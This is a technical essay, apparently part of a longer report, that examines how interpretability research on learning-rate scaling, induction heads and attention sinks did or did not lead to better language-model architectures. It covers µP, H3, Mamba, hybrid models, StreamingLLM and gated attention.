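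### Fitting the learning rate without a theory

Developers can also treat the best learning rate as Kaplan and colleagues treated loss, by measuring it on many small models and fitting a curve. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, on a scale that few others could afford. They trained 3,700 models on a total of about 100 trillion tokens, which took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 processors. The result, which they call Step Law, is a pair of formulas:

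learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, but N now excludes the embeddings, and batch size is measured in tokens. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues checked this case by training 120 models with different combinations of the two settings. The formulas' choice gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest they found, while earlier fitted rules gave losses 0.37% to 0.95% above it. As the recalculation of GPT-3 showed, even differences this small can take a lot of compute to make up.

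Fitting Step Law took about thirty times as many tokens as the search for GPT-3's settings, mostly on larger models, but it covers the batch size and the amount of data, which µP's derivation leaves out. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) describes the two approaches as complementary for this reason. Anyone can now use the formulas without repeating the search, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the formulas hold.

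This makes it hard to know when the formulas will stop holding. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a similar law at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but theirs lowers the learning rate by 22% when the amount of data doubles, whereas Step Law raises it by 24%. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues fixed the batch size and studied the constant-learning-rate phase of training, while Li and colleagues also tuned the batch size and let the learning rate decay.

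### Where transfer works, and why

Later experiments generally confirm that learning rates can transfer across widths, but cast doubt on the original explanation. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (Hayou, 2025) notes that earlier support consisted of experiments and heuristic arguments. Its proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the assumption about sums on language models during training. If updates accumulate while the existing weights' products cancel, changing the weights by 1% affects a wide network's activations more than a narrow one's. They found this larger effect only briefly at the start of training. After that, a 1% change in the weights changed the activations by about 1% at every width, so networks of different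 widths needed updates of the same relative size, whereas µP prescribes smaller ones for wider networks.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, compensated. Later in training, the relative size of an update depends on the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. In the fourfold example, µP cuts the learning rate to a quarter, so relative updates end up half as large unless the developer also raises the coefficient fourfold to keep them the same. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well only with the raised coefficient, which means that weight decay eventually cancels µP's scaling. They concluded that µP works mainly as a longer warm-up, and that a stronger explicit warm-up can largely replace it. If they are right, Yang and colleagues' explanation of why their rule works is partly wrong.

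Newer architectures may also need the rule less. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Zhou and colleagues trained such models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, using either a fitted learning rate or an extended version of µP. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with µP, a small gap between single runs. The team also checked for the growth in activations that µP is supposed to prevent. They did not find it in the standard set-up, but it returned when they removed a normalisation step from the attention mechanism. That step was by then a common part of the architecture and had already solved much of the problem.

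The evidence on other kinds of scaling is mixed. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the µP rules for mixtures of experts assume a fixed number of experts, though experiments suggest that settings can transfer when the number changes. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still calls reliable transfer an open problem for models with many small experts (for example, more than 128).

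Developers still use µP. Kosson and colleagues list Cohere and the makers of Falcon among the developers whose published recipes include a variant of it. The evidence is less direct for the largest commercial models. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used µP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a µP paper co-written by OpenAI staff, though a citation alone is weak evidence.

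### The size of activations and their meaning

µP is a clear counterexample to the claim that knowledge of a network's inside cannot specify a training setting. Yang and colleagues started from the size of activations, which is an internal quantity, and ended with a learning rate. They could do so because they expressed that size in terms of the network's width, its initial weights and its learning rate, all of which developers choose anyway. Requiring the size to stay constant then left an equation to solve for the settings. On this evidence, the structural view is too broad if it covers all knowledge of a network's inside. It may still be right about features and circuits.

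The theory behind µP describes how large activations are, not what they mean. Someone who knew the typical size of the activations in every layer could not tell from that which direction represents French. Because the theory treats the activations in a wide layer as more or less interchangeable random numbers, the same rule applies to translation, image classification and language modelling, and Yang and colleagues tested it on all three.

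A developer can also work out the ratios before training starts, because the argument about sums needs no trained network. A feature or circuit forms during training, so by the time a researcher finds it, the developer has already chosen that run's settings. The finding could only help with the next model, and only if it also applied there.

µP gives little reason to assume that it would. Yang and colleagues point out that transfer is useful only because the best settings stabilise at a small width while the function that the network learns keeps changing as the network grows. If the small model had already learned the same function, there would be no reason to train the large one. They call the best settings "coarse" and the learned function "fine", and they leave open why the settings stabilise so much sooner. Features and circuits are part of the learned function, so evidence that learning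 rates transfer is not evidence that findings about features do.

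## Induction heads and the sequence models designed after them

The induction head is a circuit that does recur across models, and researchers have found it in transformers of very different sizes. It is a pair of attention heads that together detect a repeated pattern in a text and predict that the pattern will continue. It is also the subject of the best-documented claim that a circuit finding made AI systems more capable. In a list of cases where interpretability led to better models, Potts (2025), *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, includes the improvement of a family of language models called state-space models through the discovery of induction heads. The papers on those models do credit the discovery, but it mainly provided a way to test, with little compute, a design that someone had already thought of.

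### How an induction head completes a pattern

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, weights each position by how well it matches, and adds up the weighted values. Roughly, the query describes what to search for, the key describes what a position can be found by, and the value is what the head copies from that position.

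Suppose that a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and that the latest token is another "Mrs". "Dursley" is a good guess for the next token, but one head on its own can't easily find it. The head could search for the earlier "Mrs", but the word it needs is one position further on, and the key at that position describes "Dursley", not the word before it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem:

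1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, a matching head at the new "Mrs" searches for a position that came after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley", copies it, and so makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction.

In general, if the text contains A B and then A again, the pair of heads predicts B. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never occurred together in training, so the model can't be relying on memorised common word pairs.

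### A sudden change early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text, without any change to its parameters. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, an approach they took from the 2020 scaling-law paper, which several of them had co-written. They hoped that reverse engineering models would help people anticipate safety problems in more powerful ones.

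"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, with little variation between small and large models. Induction heads formed during the rise. Single-layer transformers formed none, because the circuit needs two layers, and they developed little in-context learning.

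The change is large enough to appear in the overall training loss as a bump, where the loss briefly falls faster than just before or after. This is unusual, because learning a skill such as arithmetic would change the overall loss far too little to see. Olsson and colleagues ran models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* to see how their predictions had changed. After the bump, the models were much better at completing "Dursleys", which comes up repeatedly. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage was followed by "Dursley".

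Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a shared window does not prove that induction heads cause the improvement. A more general ability, such as combining the work of several layers, might emerge then and produce both. They therefore ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

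In the other, they removed individual heads from trained models more than 50,000 times and measured the effect. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence is weaker for small models that also contain ordinary neural layers, and the team did not run these experiments on its full-scale models.

Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models (2025)* describes switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence about pattern completion, but weaker evidence about the more abstract kinds of in-context learning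 that made the original hypothesis interesting.

Research on induction heads has also come close to producing advice on how to set context length during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples the wait. This could be a reason for developers to begin training on short passages, but the result comes from a minimal task and a modified transformer, and it would need to be tested in real pretraining before anyone could rely on it.

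### H3 and the recall tests

The designers who took up the induction head wanted to replace attention, because attention is expensive on long texts. Each token has to be compared with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state. In its simplest form it works like this:

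h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A determines how much of the old state the model keeps, B what it writes into the state, and C what it reads out. The computation per token is the same regardless of text length. These models did well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers on language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small artificial tasks to find what was missing. In the induction-head task, the model sees 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears somewhere in the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then one of the letters, and has to give the number paired with that letter. If the letter is "a", the answer is 2. Fu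 and colleagues justified their choice of tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve them underlies most in-context learning in transformers.

Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed the induction-head task. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models lacked two abilities, remembering the token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They then built a layer called H3 to supply both:

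output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are the query, key and value, and each SSM is a small state-space model. The multiplication is element by element. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". The shift model delays the keys by one token, so the layer still has the key for "a" when it reads "3". The inner multiplication passes the "3" on because the previous token was "a". The diagonal model then stores the "3" for the rest of the text, and the multiplication by Q outputs it when the current token is "a" again.

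The steps resemble those of an induction head. The delayed key serves the same function as the previous-token head, and multiplying by Q performs the matching. The team describes the layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute and already used the same multiplications, so the resemblance may not mean that they copied the circuit into the architecture. The resemblance may also come from the task, since any method of solving the task has to connect each token with the one before.

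Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text to see whether the tests predicted performance on real language. They reported the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. They also built hybrids, in which two layers use attention and the rest use the design that needs less compute.

| Layer | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
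|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 passed both tests and closed most of the gap to the transformer. However, the tests did not reliably predict how models would rank on perplexity. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tests but had worse perplexity.

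The last column is more of a problem for the claim that the tests led to a better architecture. Gated State Spaces scored close to chance (5%) on the induction-head task, but with two attention layers it almost caught up with H3, whose lead in loss shrank from 0.13 to 0.01. The attention layers could presumably do the recall for the whole network, so it hardly mattered whether the other layers could do it too. Both hybrids beat the pure transformer, and later developers adopted such designs in hybrid form.

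Fu and colleagues then trained H3 hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a widely used text dataset, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. Another group had trained GPT-Neo with its own settings, so this comparison doesn't give a reliable estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a comparable transformer.

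### Hyena and Mamba

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping group of researchers, reported the saving in compute more directly. It described its design tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and cited the induction-head paper among others. The researchers made the recall test harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. Their design, Hyena, alternates a long convolution, which mixes information from many earlier positions according to a fixed pattern of weights, with gating, which multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current input. On recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%, while the other designs without attention scored almost nothing.

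After 15 billion tokens of training on the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer of the same size. Hyena used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations and the transformer used 4.77 × 10¹⁹, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 if the small difference in perplexity is ignored. The smaller Hyena model, with 153 million parameters against the transformer's 125 million, saved almost no compute. At the 2,000-token length used in these runs, Hyena was no faster than a well-optimised version of attention, even when it used fewer operations, but at 64,000 tokens it was a hundred times faster.

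Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used the induction-head task and a second task, selective copying, in which a model must remember some tokens and ignore the filler between them. In earlier state-space models, A, B and C are the same for every token, so a model can learn to remember whatever came ten tokens ago but can't select a token by its content. Gu and Dao made B and C, along with a step size that controls how fast the state changes, depend on the current input. The model can then write an important token into the state and keep it there while it processes filler.

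With this change, the model's settings vary from token to token, so it can no longer use the fast convolution methods that made state-space models practical to train. Much of the paper therefore describes a way to run the computation efficiently on graphics processors. This method did not come from work on induction heads, and without it Mamba would have been too slow to be competitive.

Mamba solved the induction-head task and continued to solve it on sequences of more than a million tokens. Gu and Dao also reported that their 3-billion-parameter language model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. The larger transformers were from Pythia, an open model family that was not the strongest available. In a more informative comparison, using their own runs with up to a billion parameters, Gu and Dao reported that Mamba did better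 than a modern transformer recipe.

### What the first tests had missed

By the end of 2023, several designs without attention had solved the recall tests perfectly, and their developers reported that they matched transformers on language. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) tested the language claim by training 17 models of different designs on the same data and infrastructure, with an up-to-date transformer as the baseline. A gap remained. With about 360 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, attention reached a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 9.79 for RWKV (another design without standard attention), 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. Bias against Hyena is an unlikely explanation, since Christopher Ré worked on both Hyena and this study. Hyena most likely came out behind this time because the transformer was trained with a stronger recipe.

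To find the tokens responsible, Arora and colleagues picked out those that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the same passage, such as the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. They left out pairs that appear more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model can memorise those. The remaining cases made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena.

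A Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a loss of 1.61 on the recall tokens, compared with 0.77 for a transformer with 125 million. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the total, so this difference of 0.84 adds about 0.054 to Hyena's average loss. The whole gap between the two models was about 0.05, so recall explains all of it, and Hyena was slightly better on the other tokens. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted the recall tokens worse than a transformer with 70 million.

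The designs had passed the earlier tests because those tests were too easy. Each required recalling only one item, always at the end of the sequence, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many acts of recall at unpredictable positions, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Arora and colleagues therefore devised multi-query associative recall, in which a model is given several pairs and then has to recall the partner of each of several letters. With 8,192 possible tokens, attention solved this at a width of 64 for every length they tried, up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions needed a width at least as large as the length of the sequence, which takes away much of their computational advantage as the text gets longer.

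They also tested the diagnosis by adding back small amounts of attention, starting from a simple gated convolution called BaseConv and changing three of its layers. The table gives results for models of about 360 million parameters, with the compute needed to process 2,048 tokens.

| Design | Perplexity | Compute (10¹² operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 6.23 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 4.81 |
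| with attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 5.06 |
| with attention only at tokens that had occurred before | 9.54 | 5.06 |
| with attention where the model learned to apply it | 9.59 | 5.06 |
| with full attention in the three layers | 8.59 | 5.10 |

Adding attention to BaseConv at random tokens made it worse (though it helped a little at a smaller size), while adding the same amount at repeated tokens brought it almost level with the transformer. This is strong evidence that BaseConv's weakness was recall.

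Full attention in three layers did better still, and beat the transformer with 18% less compute. Recall cannot explain that lead, because the hybrid also did better on the other tokens, which are far more numerous. In the smaller pair of models, its perplexity was 2.01 against the transformer's 2.16 on the recall tokens, and 10.76 against 12.45 on all the others. The recall analysis explains why a low-compute design needs some attention, but not why a mixture should be better than attention alone.

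### From research models to Qwen and Kimi

H3, Hyena and the original Mamba are no longer current designs. In 2023, people concerned about safety discussed whether H3 showed that publishing interpretability research was risky. One reply was that earlier advances credited to interpretability had never contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that no real gain had persisted as models grew. That was fair at the time, because H3 had been tested only up to 2.7 billion parameters.

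Much larger models that people use have since adopted hybrid designs. The most important layer in these later hybrids is Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published at the end of 2024. Older linear attention adds each new value to the state, so values stored under similar keys mix together. Gated DeltaNet first subtracts what the state already holds under the new key, then writes the new value, and a gate lets it clear out old material. Its developers presented it as a remedy for poor retrieval and poor performance on long texts. Although that motivation concerns recall, the subtraction step, known as the delta rule, doesn't come from the study of induction heads, and researchers had already applied it to linear attention in 2021.

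Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, which it released in September 2025. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses attention with a gate on its output. Alibaba said it chose Gated DeltaNet because it had shown better in-context learning than Mamba's successor and another less compute-intensive alternative to attention. It also reported that the model matched or beat its older 32-billion-parameter model for less than a tenth of the training cost. This is weak evidence for the layer's benefits, because most of the saving presumably came from activating so few parameters. Alibaba kept the same basic layout for Qwen3.5 in 2026.

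Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, gives a cleaner figure. It has 48 billion parameters, again with about 3 billion active, and combines a refined version of Gated DeltaNet with attention in the same three-to-one ratio. Moonshot tested the new layer on three artificial tasks, including multi-query associative recall, which Arora and colleagues had introduced. It then compared the model's scaling curve with that of a full-attention model and reported a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. The larger benefit comes after training, when Moonshot reported that the model uses up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values and generates text up to six times as fast for contexts of a million tokens.

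IBM and Nvidia have also released hybrids, built with Mamba-2 layers. The Chinese company MiniMax used hybrids with mostly linear attention for its early 2025 models, but returned to full attention for M2. Its engineers said the hybrid had looked fine on standard benchmarks but was weaker at multi-step reasoning, which became clear only at larger scale. A recall test on a two-layer network would probably not have revealed this weakness.

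So the 2023 reply no longer holds in its strong form. Designs descended from this research have continued to be used in models with tens of billions of parameters or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use such designs too. But later models have a weaker connection to the induction-head circuit. Fu and colleagues cited induction heads as the reason for their tests. By the time of Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, developers were concerned with recall and in-context learning as abilities, and could measure both without knowing which heads in a transformer produce them.

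### What would have happened without the circuit

Nearly every ingredient of H3 was available before March 2022, when Anthropic published its paper on induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to work on memory in 1969 and to Hopfield networks in 1982. In 2014 and 2016, researchers tested neural networks on a version of the task very close to the one in the H3 paper, where Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 study as their source. The state-space model S4 dates from 2021. The Gated State Spaces paper combined its layers with attention before H3 appeared.

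Even the weakness was partly known by 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues reported in their scaling paper that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but fell behind on later ones. Sorting the later tokens, as Arora and colleagues eventually did, could have shown which ones accounted for the gap. Their method compares predictions with the text and doesn't require looking inside a model.

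The circuit gave designers a reason to take a toy task seriously. Most small puzzles that could be used to compare two architectures have no bearing on language, but Olsson and colleagues had connected this one to a mechanism in real transformers, and the mechanism to a visible drop in the loss. A designer could then expect a layer that failed the puzzle to do badly on text too. The finding also helped to settle the size of the test models. Arora and colleagues followed Olsson's team in training models of two layers, the smallest number in which an ordinary transformer can form an induction head.

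The test is useful because it takes little compute. Training one of the 125-million-parameter models in the H3 comparison on 50 billion tokens takes nearly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, whereas a two-layer network on sequences of 30 tokens needs a negligible fraction of that. A designer can therefore reject dozens of ideas before training a single language model. Unlike a scaling law, the test does not give a predicted value for each training setting. It can show that a layer cannot recall, but someone still has to invent a layer that can, make it run fast on real hardware and find out whether it works at scale. Passing the test does not guarantee that it will, as the gated convolutions showed.

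Designers still use and extend the task. *Geometric SSM (2025)* introduces a version in which the cue is a sequence of several tokens. This is hard for Mamba's selection mechanism on its own, because it selects what to store based only on the current token. *Context-Selective State Space Models (2025)* also includes a task whose cues and answers are several symbols long, drawn from a vocabulary of seven.

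How much sooner the hybrids arrived because of the induction-head paper is a matter of judgement. The H3 team at Stanford was already trying to make state-space models work on language and had the older recall task, and a competitor had already tried mixing in attention. The team would probably have reached a similar diagnosis within a year or so without the paper. If the eventual gain in training compute is around 1.2, as both Hyena and Kimi Linear suggest, then the circuit's contribution is part of that gain for a limited time, plus any benefit from generating long texts faster over the same period. This spillover is real but smaller than even the low estimate for the corrected rule on splitting compute.

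## Attention sinks: an observed mechanism and a change of architecture

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a transformer's attention although it has little bearing on the prediction. Several models released since 2025 include a component that removes or replaces these sinks, so this may be another case of a finding about a network's internals changing an architecture. Most of the researchers involved, however, set out to make models cheaper or better.

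### Why attention needs somewhere to go

An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its matching scores into weights:

weight_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n))

Here x_i is the score of token i. The weights always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. Three scores of 0 give each token a third of the weight, and so do three scores of −10. So when no token is relevant, a head can't bring all the weights near zero by giving every token a low score.

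Suppose that three tokens have the values 0.1, 6 and 3. (Real values are lists of numbers.)

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match, no sink | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.03 |
| No match, first token is a sink | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Second token matches | 4, 8, 0 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | 5.89 |
| No match, first token deleted | –, 0, 0 | –, 0.50, 0.50 | 4.50 |

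Without a sink, the head adds 3.03 to the network's activations when it should add almost nothing. Training can solve this by giving one token a fairly high score and a value near zero. The head then puts 96% of its weight on that token, which contributes little, and can still attend to a real match when there is one.

The first token suits this role because it is the only one visible from every position. Each token in a language model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. An early layer raises a few of the first token's activations to extreme values, often in the thousands. Normalisation then turns the token into nearly the same vector whatever the text, which gives later heads a fixed key to attend to. The token's meaning hardly matters, since over 98% of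 the vocabulary had this effect when placed first.

### StreamingLLM

A chatbot stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models predict text far worse when the first tokens are dropped. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

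The last row of the example shows why. Removing the sink raises the weight on each of the other two tokens from 0.02 to 0.50, and the head produces a large output that the later layers never received in training.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside the recent ones and needs no retraining. Models from four families stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and generated each token up to 22.2 times faster than by recomputing the whole recent window for every new token, the only alternative of acceptable quality. In a test that ran exam questions together into one stream, the chat version of Llama-2-13B answered 80.9% of the easier science questions correctly with StreamingLLM, compared with 0.25% when it kept only recent tokens. The model still loses everything between the first four tokens and the recent window, so StreamingLLM doesn't give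 it a longer memory.

The finding also suggested a change to training. Xiao and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters with and without a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample. The model trained with the token needed to keep only that one as a sink for streaming, which made it easier to run, but its benchmark scores were about the same as the ordinary model's.

StreamingLLM spread quickly because it was easy to apply. Between October 2023 and January 2024, Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia added it to their software for running models, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

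### Comparing gates in five positions

Another way to let a head do nothing is to gate its output with a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × sigmoid(x W)

Here x is the input to the attention layer at the current token, W is a set of learned weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, a gate of 0.05 would cut the unwanted 3.03 to 0.15 without relying on the first token.

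In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared about 30 variants of attention gating. They put gates on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the output of the whole attention layer. They also varied whether a gate had one value per head or one per output element, whether heads shared it, and whether it multiplied or added. The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

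| Change | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Attention on first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7 |
| 16 more query heads | 5.953 | 58.5 | not reported |
| Gate on queries | 5.981 | 58.7 | not reported |
| Gate on keys | 6.016 | 59.2 | not reported |
| Gate on values | 5.820 | 59.2 | 29.7 |
| Gate on layer output | 6.017 | 59.4 | not reported |
| Gate on head output | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8 |
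| – one number per head | 5.792 | 60.1 | 7.3 |
| – shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.1 | 30.1 |
| – limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 45.1 |

The gate worked best on the output of each head, just before the layer combines the heads. Extra parameters don't explain the gain. The additional query heads added as many parameters as the best gate but helped much less, while the gate with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters and did nearly as well.

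The longest runs, on 3.5 trillion tokens, compared 1.7-billion-parameter dense models with and without the gate. Qiu and colleagues narrowed other layers of the gated model to keep the parameter counts equal. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised scores from 59.1% to 59.6% on MMLU and from 69.1% to 70.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gate also made training more stable. In a deeper network trained on a trillion tokens, a learning rate of 0.008 made the ordinary model diverge, while the gated one trained normally and did slightly better than it had at a lower rate. The gate added less than 2% to the running time.

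The corrected Chinchilla formula allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. In the 3.5-trillion-token run, the gate lowered the loss by about 0.008. Achieving the same reduction without the gate would take about 20% more compute, split well between parameters and training data, so the gain is about 1.2. The loss fell by about 0.045 in the mixture-of-experts models, but the formula describes only dense models.

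The gate made a much larger difference when the team extended the models to texts longer than those they were trained on. They first trained both 1.7-billion-parameter models on texts of 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored almost the same on RULER, a long-context benchmark. They then stretched the context to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, without further training. At that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the attention sink adapts poorly to the rescaling.

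### Did the sinks lead to the gate?

The Qwen gate came mostly from work on gating, which designers had used since the LSTM, rather than from research on attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues began with a puzzling result about Switch Heads, a design in which a gate selects among several experts within attention. When they reduced the experts to one, leaving nothing to select, most of the gain remained. This suggested that the gate itself was useful, so they tested it in five positions. They looked at attention sinks afterwards, when they examined why the best gate worked.

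Their measurements also suggest that removing the sinks isn't the main source of the gain. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 can't switch a head off, and the first token still received 45.1% of the attention when it was used. Yet this gate achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Normalising each head's output without a gate achieved about two-thirds.

Qiu and colleagues attribute much of this to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, computing the values and combining the heads are both matrix multiplications with nothing non-linear between them, so for each head they are equivalent to a single, rather restricted matrix multiplication. Adding a non-linearity between the two steps lets the layer compute more. This also explains why a gate after the combining step did almost nothing.

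In an earlier case, the analysis did come first. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues published a paper on quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Extreme activations make this difficult. They removed these outliers, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "by helping attention heads do nothing", and one of their methods was a gate. Qiu and colleagues call this the closest work to their own. They might have tried putting a gate in the same position without it, since their search covered most of the obvious positions.

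### Released models

OpenAI took a different approach in gpt-oss, the open-weight models that it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned term in the denominator of the softmax:

weight_i = e^(x_i) / (e^s + e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n))

The term e^s works like an extra token whose value is zero, so the model doesn't need to use the first token as a sink. With s = 4 and three scores of 0, each real token gets a weight of 0.017 and the output is 0.16. *Affine-Scaled Attention* traces the idea to the "off-by-one" softmax that Evan Miller proposed in 2023, which has a fixed 1 in place of e^s.

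Here OpenAI acknowledges the influence of the earlier work by citing both Miller and StreamingLLM for the design. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model that lacks the term, so the size of any gain is unknown. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with the same kind of term.

Qwen3-Next's full-attention layers use the gate that performed best in Alibaba's tests. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, presents the gate as a way to reduce "low-rank issues", which is the non-linearity argument again, and separately lists the removal of sinks as an aid to numerical stability. Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention* counts 15 gated-attention layers among the 60 in the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Other designers now add the gate specifically because of sinks, as in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026).

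### What the 2026 experiments found

Experiments in 2026 confirm that gates remove sinks but suggest a smaller benefit. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate cut attention to the first token about thirteenfold in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues at New York University trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found that gates had the same effect on sinks, with "minimal impact on perplexity".

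The Qwen team also found a small gain in a follow-up, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens, the gate lowered the final loss from 1.964 to 1.957, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.1 by the same rough method as before.

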